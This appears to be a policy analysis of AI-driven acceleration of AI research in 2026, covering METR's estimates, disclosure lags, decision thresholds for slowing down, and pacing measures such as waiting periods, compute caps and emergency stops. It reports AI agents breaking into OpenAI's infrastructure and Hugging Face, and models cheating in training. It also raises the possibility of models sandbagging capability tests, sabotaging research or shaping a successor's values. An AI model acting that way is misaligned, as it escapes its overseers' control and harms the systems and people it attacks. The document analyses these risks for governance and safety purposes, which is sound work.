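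TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, where models still appear weaker than people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI research proposals resembled later human work in their broad direction but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. Agreement with human researchers is an imperfect standard, since most of them might reject a good new idea.

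### Faster training code

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by a factor of about three. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a factor of about 52. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a factor of four.

The test measures how well a model can pursue a fixed goal through repeated trials, and compares generations of models on equal terms. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have spent years tuning the code for real training runs, so a 52-fold gain in the test does not mean Anthropic can train its next model 52 times faster.

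### The pace from one model to the next

The most direct sign of acceleration would be less time between equally large model improvements. Release dates are a poor guide, because companies may split one advance into several releases or hold a model back. OpenAI left a gap in its releases when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the model already existed.

A better method is to plot capability against time, including models the company hasn't released. METR staff did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half.

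*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025.

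A company needs that last step because models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. The public version of the index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it. The speedup came well before agents did much of the work at AI companies, and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Outsiders can see such a change in public benchmarks, but they lack the records of staff time, experiments and computing power needed to explain it.

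### How far behind are outsiders?

Outsiders can test a model once it is public, as Jaffe and Sherburn did, and read its system card, the safety document published with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment came out. But the public models alone were compatible with a single jump in capability at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, an explanation that became untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models were included.

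Companies also choose how to word what they publish. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but placed it below a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of what Anthropic believed.

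The law does little to give outsiders the evidence that companies see first. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the public doesn't receive them. OpenAI has called for a rule requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

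A few cases give a rough idea of the lag:

| What the company could know | When | When the public learned of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models | Mid-2023 | September 2024 | More than a year |
| Anthropic was making training environments faster than people could check them | April 2026 | End of August 2026 | About four months |
| Anthropic's models may have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Sixteen weeks |
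| OpenAI's agents ran for more hours than its researchers worked | June 2026 at the earliest | 6 September 2026 | Up to three months |
| OpenAI's agents ran three times as long as its researchers worked | Mid-August 2026 | 6 September 2026 | Three weeks |

Pachocki recalls that he and a colleague spent the night at the office after seeing the early results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

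For signs of acceleration, the lag in 2026 was between three weeks and four months. This is probably an underestimate, since the table can only include what companies eventually disclosed or let others disclose. If research is moving at twice its former rate, an outsider who is four months behind has missed as much progress as used to take eight months.

When outside evaluators get access inside a company, the public learns of the evidence sooner, but the company can still keep some of it secret. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week after its staff finished their work at Anthropic, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

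Outsiders can also misread a slowdown. After OpenAI restricted work with Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement-learning experiments with models of that class fell by a further 59% in a week. But researchers used more computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Someone who knew only about the restriction would have thought OpenAI had slowed down far more than it had.

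### Having the data is not the same as looking at it

Companies seem to see evidence about productivity before anyone else, though they may not understand it any sooner. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were as unsure as METR's about how to combine it.

The premise that companies see the evidence first is weaker for what their agents do. OpenAI had counted its researchers' experiments since January 2025, yet its staff missed the agents' message board for months. On 20 July it discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and by the time it understood how serious their behaviour was, they had already broken into Hugging Face. The relevant records were on OpenAI's computers, but nobody had been looking for this behaviour. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only after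 OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records.

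## Why might a company be right to act on weaker evidence than a government?

A company that examines its data carefully may still be unsure whether its research is accelerating dangerously. Whether it should slow down anyway depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each possible mistake would do. A government looking at the same evidence can reasonably reach a different answer, because its mistakes usually do more harm.

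### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that dangerous acceleration is under way. Let *B* be the harm that a slowdown avoids if it is, minus the slowdown's own cost. Let *C* be the cost of slowing down if it isn't. On average, slowing down gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is the better choice when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Moving the *p* terms to the left gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*. The evidence threshold is therefore

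*C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless slowdown does 1 unit of harm and a timely one prevents 19. The choice of unit doesn't matter, because only the ratio of *B* to *C* affects the result. The threshold is then 1/20, or 5%, so a company that sees a 6% chance of dangerous acceleration should slow down. An office manager follows the same rule by clearing the building whenever the smoke alarm sounds. Most alarms are false, but staying inside during a real fire is far worse than evacuating unnecessarily.

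Suppose a government order would prevent the same 19 units of harm, but a mistaken order would do 5 units of harm. The government's threshold is then 5/24, or about 21%. If both estimate a 10% chance of danger, the company should slow down and the government should wait.

The formula compares acting now with not acting at all, so it leaves out option value, which can lower the threshold for a step that is easy to undo.

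### Why a mistaken order costs more

A company that slows its own research only has to instruct its staff, while a government has to compel people who may object. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that governments have "grave powers" that they usually shouldn't use too hastily. He wanted the US government to be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. By November he wanted that power to also cover training and internal deployment, under a well-defined administrative process.

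Such protections require officials to produce proof, which takes time. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls, given the state of risk assessment science. An official who acted on a 10% probability would have to defend an order that was probably unnecessary.

A US government order from June 2026 illustrates several of these drawbacks, although it concerned access to finished models rather than research. On 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

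The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It affected far more people than it named, because Anthropic shut off both models for every customer instead of trying to sort users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software might see their services interrupted.

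The government's use of export controls also created a precedent. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used them against a particular frontier model. Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow, that competing models offered the same capability, and that recalling a product over such a finding would set a standard that could halt releases across the industry. It also objected to a verbal directive that cited undisclosed concerns. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out these arguments but also calls the government's case persuasive.

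The episode is weaker evidence that governments are slow to change course. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after it took effect. That is only slightly longer than OpenAI's two-week training pause in August. But the department was using powers it already had. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and a mistaken statute could easily take as long to repeal.

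### How much harm can one company prevent?

In the worked example, a single company's slowdown avoids as much harm as a government order. This assumption favors the company, because an order could bind every developer in the country and so might avoid more harm.

Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, notes that a cautious company can slow down without anyone else's agreement and that its decision does little to concentrate power over AI, but that the companies still in the race go on creating the same risks. If a company acting alone would prevent only a fifth as much harm as the government would, *B* falls from 19 to 3.8 and the company's threshold rises to 1/4.8, or about 21%, so it no longer has a reason to act on weaker evidence than the government. If it would prevent even less, it should wait for stronger evidence than the government needs.

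The case for acting alone is strongest when the danger comes mainly from the company's own models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could stop those agents whatever its competitors did. If the danger is that the whole industry is moving too fast, a solo slowdown removes much less of it. It removes more if the company has a long lead, because its rivals need time to reach the point where it stopped.

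### How better data changes the probability

Even with identical thresholds, a company might have reason to act first, because its private data can change *p* more than public data can. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears when the danger is real than when it isn't.

Suppose that dangerous acceleration is under way in 20 of 1,000 situations that look alike from outside, so *p* starts at 2%. Suppose also that scores on a public benchmark jump in 60% of the dangerous situations and 30% of the harmless ones, since a new training method or a larger supply of chips can also raise scores. A jump would then occur in 12 dangerous situations and 294 harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, and seeing a jump raises *p* only to 12/306, or about 4%.

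Researchers inside the company can see a more informative signal, which is that their models are improving faster even after the researchers account for extra computing power and new methods that people devised. Suppose this signal also appears in 60% of the dangerous situations, but in only 6% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is now 10, and *p* rises to 12 out of about 71, or 17%.

Under the earlier thresholds, an outsider who has seen only the benchmark has no reason to act, but the company does because its 17% estimate is well above its 5% threshold. If the company shared its data with the government, officials would be right to take the danger seriously but wait to issue an order, because 17% is below their 21% threshold.

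Some internal data help less. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays would rise whenever researchers left more agents running, whether or not research was accelerating dangerously. A rise in the count is therefore probably very weak evidence of dangerous acceleration, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage. A company with good internal data can partly escape this dilemma because it may learn of a problem while a small correction is still enough.

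### What companies have reason to do

The 5% threshold is based on harm to everyone. A company that looks only at its own interests counts only the harm to itself, such as lawsuits, lost contracts and a damaged reputation. If that is 2% of the total, its *B* is 0.38 instead of 19 and its threshold is 1/1.38, or about 72%, so it would carry on even if the probability of danger were 50%.

| Who decides | Harm avoided (*B*) | Cost of a mistake (*C*) | Threshold |
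|---|---|---|---|
| Company that counts harm to everyone | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Government | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| Company that can prevent only a fifth of the harm | 3.8 | 1 | 21% |
| Company that counts 2% of the harm as its own | 0.38 | 1 | 72% |

The gap between 5% and 72% is the main weakness in relying on companies to act early. The formula explains what a company ought to do, but the company's incentives discourage it from doing so. Those incentives may be worse than the table suggests, because when a customer switches to a rival, the company loses business but society loses hardly anything.

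Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, thought that competition by default rewards whoever is willing to move fastest and accept the most risk. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that AI companies were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field.

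Such appeals can be sincere, since someone who puts the danger between 5% and 72% has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, including their own employer. But a company that wanted to look careful without giving anything up could make the same appeal. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

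Liability law can narrow the gap by making a company pay for more of the harm it causes. If the company's share of the harm rose from 2% to 20%, its threshold would fall from 72% to about 21%. Amodei wants new AI laws to leave existing liability intact, but he doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up". Courts also cannot collect more than a company and its insurers have, so others would still bear most of the losses from the worst disasters.

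The 2% is only an example, and nobody has measured what share of the harm companies take into account. Their leaders and employees have moral as well as financial reasons to care about it. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record more mixed and thinks Anthropic made some costly choices well but not others.

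### False alarms

A company that acts exactly at a 5% threshold will slow down needlessly 19 times out of 20. The formula accounts for this, because the benefit of one timely slowdown offsets the losses from the 19 needless ones. But after three or four false alarms, the public might stop listening and ignore a real warning.

Carlsmith worries that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Public debate may already have seen a milder backlash. According to Lawfare, Amodei thinks policy discussions swung from focusing too much on risk in 2023 and 2024 to overstating AI's benefits from 2025. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option to slow down, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained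 of a "hype train".

*C* should include the credibility a company loses from a false alarm. If that loss adds 1 to *C*, doubling it, the threshold rises from 5% to almost 10%. If it adds 4 instead, the company needs as much evidence as the government in the earlier example, so this objection can cancel the company's advantage.

How much credibility a company loses by slowing down depends on what it says about the slowdown. Outsiders didn't hear of Anthropic's April freeze for about four months, so it didn't damage public trust at the time, though a secret slowdown can't reassure anyone either. In November, Amodei described the pretraining delay as a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it, so he won't have made a false prediction if the next model turns out to be harmless. A company that says it sees a small chance of serious danger can be honest even if the danger doesn't appear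 in most cases.

A slowdown may also be useful when the alarm is false. Before the Hugging Face attack, Mowshowitz thought that AI companies would benefit from moving resources into alignment and safety, even if this slowed their capabilities research a little. If he is right, the *C* of a modest shift is close to zero, so a company should make it on almost any evidence. The same argument wouldn't justify a long halt, because its *C* is much higher.

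### Who should set the pace?

Karpf objects to letting the AI industry police itself and argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. OpenAI's public position gives critics some support. Wolfe endorsed the company's view that decisions about the pace of progress belong to democratic processes, not to individual labs. OpenAI writes that whether and how to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI's earlier *AI progress and recommendations* treated a slowdown of the whole field as a global decision that safety research could inform.

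This objection is strong when a company tries to set the pace for others, but much weaker when it slows only itself. Nobody elected OpenAI or Anthropic to speed AI up, either. In August, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that no law explicitly prohibited a company from letting a self-improvement loop run indefinitely. Slowing down gives legislators more time to decide, while racing ahead may leave them with few choices.

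Democratic control also requires information. Wolfe wanted to begin with more openness about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because voters and officials cannot judge what they don't know about. A company that slows down and later resumes on secret evidence makes both decisions for everyone else. It can answer much of the legitimacy objection by publishing its reasons, even if it must withhold technical details.

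Agreements between companies are harder to defend. If all the leading developers slowed down together, customers would have no equally advanced alternative, and the companies might break competition law. The case for government approval is much stronger when a decision affects the whole market.

### Governments have cheap options too

The government in the example could only issue a costly order or do nothing. Real governments can also demand data, require tests or issue an order that expires after a month unless they renew it. Karpf cites the former regulator Lina Khan, who argues that the US Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing rules much more aggressively. If one of these steps costs 1 and avoids harm of 19, the government's threshold is 5%, the same as the company's. The argument for lower thresholds applies to low-cost, reversible steps, and a company has more of them available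 today than a government does.

That could change if the US government helps develop the tools that employees of the leading developers asked for in July. Carlsmith considers domestic regulation a natural solution because one of the state's main functions is to coordinate people who cannot coordinate by themselves.

A targeted measure can have wide effects. The June order restricted access for foreign nationals, but every customer lost access. Officials would need to know how a company's systems work before they could estimate how much disruption even a small intervention would cause.

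### Can a company trust its own reading?

A company could adopt the right threshold and still avoid acting on it by interpreting its data generously. In the earlier example, the internal signal had a likelihood ratio of 10 and raised *p* to 17%. If staff convince themselves that the ratio is 2.5, *p* rises only to 4.9%, just below the threshold, and work continues. They could do this without lying, by preferring a less alarming explanation when several are plausible, and METR found that much of Anthropic's most informative evidence had several plausible explanations.

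A company that wants to impress investors may instead exaggerate how fast its models are improving, although it has less reason to back the exaggeration with a costly slowdown. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, says that "internal results" make him strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. Outsiders cannot tell from this statement whether he is too worried or not worried enough.

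Evaluators inside the company can check its interpretation, but Karpf doubts that they will stay independent. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited it before it collapsed. He also argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them.

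His worry about pay is reasonable, but the first results are better than he expected. Two months after his article, METR published a blunter estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic than the company had given in its own public report, though Anthropic still decided how much of the supporting evidence readers could see.

### Was 2026 too early?

In September, Amodei argued that it was time to slow down, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of agents that was more capable and just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the formula, AI's growing role in building its successors raises *p*, and the attack raises *B*.

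Amodei didn't want a pause in 2023 because he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. This reason also concerns *B*, because a slowdown avoids little harm if it gives researchers nothing useful to do, however likely the danger is. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

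Others thought action in 2026 would be premature. In June, Giansiracusa saw no cause for concern and considered AI-written code helpful but not "a great leap". In July, OpenAI thought the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, signed the employees' letter without knowing whether or when a slowdown would be necessary.

By December, METR had measured the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI, which made Giansiracusa's doubt that it was happening hard to maintain. His doubt that it is dangerous is harder to dismiss, because models can improve twice as fast without anyone losing control of them, and no one has shown at what speed the safeguards would fail.

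Some people thought Amodei hadn't gone far enough. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. In August, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier developer, though he added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

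Mowshowitz's position before the Hugging Face attack comes closest to the idea of two thresholds. He thought it was premature to force every developer to slow down, partly because the available tools were poor. On the same evidence, he thought that companies should already be moving resources from capabilities to safety and that governments should be preparing to do more.

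## How can a company slow automated research from the inside?

Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that calling for pacing is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways to do it. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that any measure that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as computing power or the labour of people and AI, or add a safeguard that makes the company use its inputs less efficiently. A measure loses some of its effect when researchers can replace the input they have lost with one they still have.

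### Waiting periods

Anthropic has promised a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise in full, and it rules out only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei compares the idea to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

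Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that while a new model is held back, researchers continue automated research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. With a two-week wait, they always have the model that was newest two weeks earlier. This slows their work only a little when models improve slowly, but a lot when models improve quickly.

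The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland writes for, makes a similar argument for a much longer wait of perhaps nine months. Its *How to pace the US frontier* adds that, apart from any effect on speed, the wait delays when a model doing AI research becomes capable enough to sabotage that research or to shape its successor's values to match its own.

A waiting period expires by itself, so nobody has to decide to end it. This makes it the easiest measure to undo, but research with the new model can then begin before anyone has shown that the model is safe. The law Amodei proposes would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, while in Anthropic's voluntary trial the company makes that decision.

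### A model finishes training on day 0

Suppose a company finishes training a model on day 0 and follows Anthropic's wording to the letter. For the next 14 days, its staff may do the following:

| Work | With the new model | With its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Write code or design experiments for the next model | No | Yes |
| Generate training data for the next model | No | Yes |
| Test the new model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour | Yes | Yes |
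| Do safety research that doesn't aim to raise capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Serve customers | Yes | Yes |

Staff can keep using the previous model for everything they used it for before. They can also use it to prepare a queue of experiments for the new model to start as soon as the wait ends, which recovers some of the lost time.

Customers could in theory get the new model before the company's own capabilities researchers. The AI Futures Project would welcome this because society would see what a model can do before it speeds up research. But companies usually use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, so delaying the researchers' access by 14 days would rarely let customers have it first.

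It is also unclear when day 0 is. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that it would be hard to say when training ends. Companies train models in stages, and a copy saved partway through may already be useful for research. Anthropic's 14 days begin after training, and the wording doesn't specify whether researchers may use an unfinished copy before then. A company could also declare a model finished early, let the two weeks pass, and call the rest of its training an update.

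Small updates are a bigger problem for the law Amodei proposes, which would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose that means five points on some capability index, and a company produces an update worth two points every week. No single update triggers the rule, yet after five weeks the researchers have a model ten points better without ever having had to wait. Anthropic's own promise covers every model that advances the frontier, so a strict reading would include small updates, but the company decides what counts as a new model.

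elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, offer a definition that would close this gap (elifland is Lifland's username). Researchers could use only models that are no more capable than the best one the company had trained by a set time earlier. With a 14-day wait and two points of progress a week, they would always be four points behind, however finely the company divided its updates. This requires a trustworthy measure of capability. A company might train its models to do badly on tests of research skill, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this.

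### Research compute caps

In Larsen and Dean's example of a research compute cap, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. Safety research and the classifiers that detect misuse each rise from 4% to 11%.

To apply the cap, the company logs every job on its chips, including who started it and how long it ran. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, partly with AI and partly by hand. Some of this record-keeping already exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power.

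When a company caps the computing power used for research, researchers keep their newest model but can run fewer agents and experiments. They will presumably drop the least promising ones first, so a 70% cut in computing power should reduce progress by less than 70%. A percentage cap also loosens as the company grows, because 19% of twice as many chips allows twice as much research. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed limit, such as 10% of what a company was spending on computing power at the end of 2026.

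The AI Futures Project expects a constant percentage cap to cause most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, and a long waiting period to slow progress more once they are strong. elifland and romeo think caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, but would ideally use both.

A company can get around a cap by paying another firm to generate training data with AI, or by training on records of its customers' conversations, which take no research computing power to produce. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither. Management can lift a cap by reassigning chips, but may first have to take back computing power it has promised to customers.

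### Delayed training runs

Postponing a pretraining run stops one very large job, but research agents keep working and everyone keeps access to existing models. The company can also use the chips reserved for the run on other experiments, so it may eventually start the run with better data and methods. A delay therefore slows research more if the company also caps research computing power or gives the spare chips to customers. Lifland considers Anthropic's six-week delay less important than the 14-day wait would be if the company kept it in place throughout a period of rapid progress.

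A company's leaders can undo such a delay with one decision. OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face attack was harder to reverse because it had interrupted many running jobs, and staff had to clear each one before it resumed. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model.

### Moving people and chips to safety

A company can give more computing power to safety without slowing its capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. New capabilities arrive on the same dates if the extra chips for safety come from customers, and later if they come from capabilities research. The delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new capability, but it also exposes the world to the risk at each level of capability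 for longer.

In one of Gan's cases, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Taking chips from customers and using them early for safety research lowers it to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. Nobody knows whether safety research reduces risk as quickly as it does in Gan's model. If it does, a company could remove much of the risk by moving chips from customers to safety research. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't be an internal research slowdown, because capabilities research would continue at full speed.

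Staff transfers are also harder to interpret now that agents do much of the work. If 100 engineers move to security and their colleagues take over their agents, the company loses less than 100 engineers' worth of research. It loses more if it moves the people who decide which problems are worth working on, because models are still weaker at that. Managers can send people back at any time, though anyone who has spent months on another project will need time to catch up.

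### Restricting who may use a model

A company can also keep a model running but limit which teams may use it or what tasks they may use it for, as Anthropic did with one frontier model in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research in sandboxes and public release. At this stage OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour.

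Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders makes recommendations about safeguards. Senior management, which also runs the business, can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees its decisions.

Limiting access to models by team is fairly simple, because the company controls its employees' accounts. Limits by task are harder to enforce, since the same engineer may ask a model to fix both a customer's bug and a training script, and someone has to examine the work to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some practice.

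Researchers who lose access to one model can switch to another, as OpenAI's researchers mostly did when the company restricted work with Astra. Results can also spread between teams. A product team with permission to use a model might build a tool with it, and capabilities researchers might then use the tool without using the model itself.

### Stopping agents that are already running

OpenAI can also stop a model mid-task. Its training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

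Those 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Under OpenAI's August targets for alerting staff and ruling out a false alarm, an agent could still misbehave for about an hour before it stopped. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI uses automated investigators and classifiers that read a model's internal activity to find trouble sooner. Automatic stops save the most time because no one has to act first.

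An emergency stop works only on agents the company knows about, and it can't reverse what they have already done. It also barely slows research if the company restarts the agents the next morning. But it limits the damage from a single incident and gives staff time to decide whether they need a longer measure.

### Telling capabilities research from safety research

A waiting period or compute cap is only as strict as the company's definition of capabilities research. Anthropic's wording depends on the research's aim, whereas Larsen and Dean go by its effect and count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer.

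Anthropic's repair of its training environments in the spring could count as safety or capabilities research, depending on whether it is judged by its aim or its effects. The company's aim was safety, since it wanted to stop its models learning to cheat. But models trained on sound tasks probably also become better at real work, in which case Larsen and Dean would count the repair as capabilities research. Judging by aims lets a company label almost any project as safety research, since most have some safety purpose. Judging by effects is harder to abuse, but it would restrict some of the most useful safety research.

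Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They think this is tolerable as long as nobody can gain much capability from work the company has put in the other category. That still requires someone to estimate how much capability a project will add, often before anyone has done it.

The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the question by requiring companies to publish their safety research, including most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would be paying for improvements that its competitors could also use. But publication would also reveal how the company's real systems work, so safety researchers would be reluctant to experiment on them, and their results might be less useful. The group would therefore allow some redactions and start with about 5% of computing power, a small enough share that using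 all of it for capabilities would do no great harm. Any advance that companies published would still help less careful developers.

### Fixed limits or safety cases?

Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on a set date, but its pretraining delay ends only when the company is satisfied with its progress on safety and security. People who want to slow AI down disagree about which kind of rule is better.

The AI Futures Project currently prefers limits that companies set in advance, particularly compute caps. The main alternative is a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei is closer to the safety-case approach. He wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and he wants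 the government to have the power to block dangerous models. However, his waiting period is a fixed limit.

Westover argues that safety cases would make companies slow down too late. A company that plans to stop just short of danger may find that it can't stop as quickly as it expected. Safety cases for individual models also miss dangers that don't depend on deployment, such as the theft of research that lets someone else build the same model. And a company that may have to stop if a test goes badly has a reason to run fewer tests that could reveal problems.

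Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to show that a highly capable model is safe, even in theory. Honest auditors might therefore reject every safety case, which would amount to an indefinite halt. Westover thinks it more likely that commercial pressure would lead auditors to approve dangerous models, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

A good safety case has advantages over a cap. If a company catches a model trying to train its successor to share its goals, it ought to withdraw the model and find out what went wrong, but a cap would leave the model running on fewer chips. Safety cases also reward companies for choosing safer designs that cost more, such as models that reason in text people can read. A company with strong evidence of safety can proceed now and delay later, when models are more dangerous and extra time is worth more.

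These arguments come from the AI Futures Project itself. Shortly after the employees' letter in July, it said that its best guess at the ideal system of regulation was a limit on assessed risk, but that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether anyone can assess the risks well enough yet. The group's example was a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month, which is useless if assessors can't tell 1% from 3%. The group notes that METR's report on risks at frontier developers contains no numerical risk estimates.

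A fixed limit is a better first step than a safety case for a company responding to evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Research can speed up before any single model is dangerous, so even an honest safety case might pass. A company acting alone may also end up judging its own safety case, whereas everyone in the company can see whether 14 days have passed. But a fixed limit would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults were found in alignment tests. A company that relies on caps and waiting periods still needs such tests, and someone with the authority to withdraw a model that fails them.

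## How much time does each kind of slowdown buy?

Estimates of how much time a slowdown measure buys come from mathematical models of the research process, because nobody can run the same year of AI research both with and without the measure. By these estimates, Anthropic's two main November measures buy between a few days and a little over a month, while a deep cut in research computing power could buy a year or more.

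### From labour and chips to better software

In these models, software progress means getting more capability out of each unit of computing power. Researchers, human or AI, think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple version by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Most such models also allow for ideas becoming harder to find, which gives

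growth rate of *S* = *k* × *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45 / *S*^*β*.

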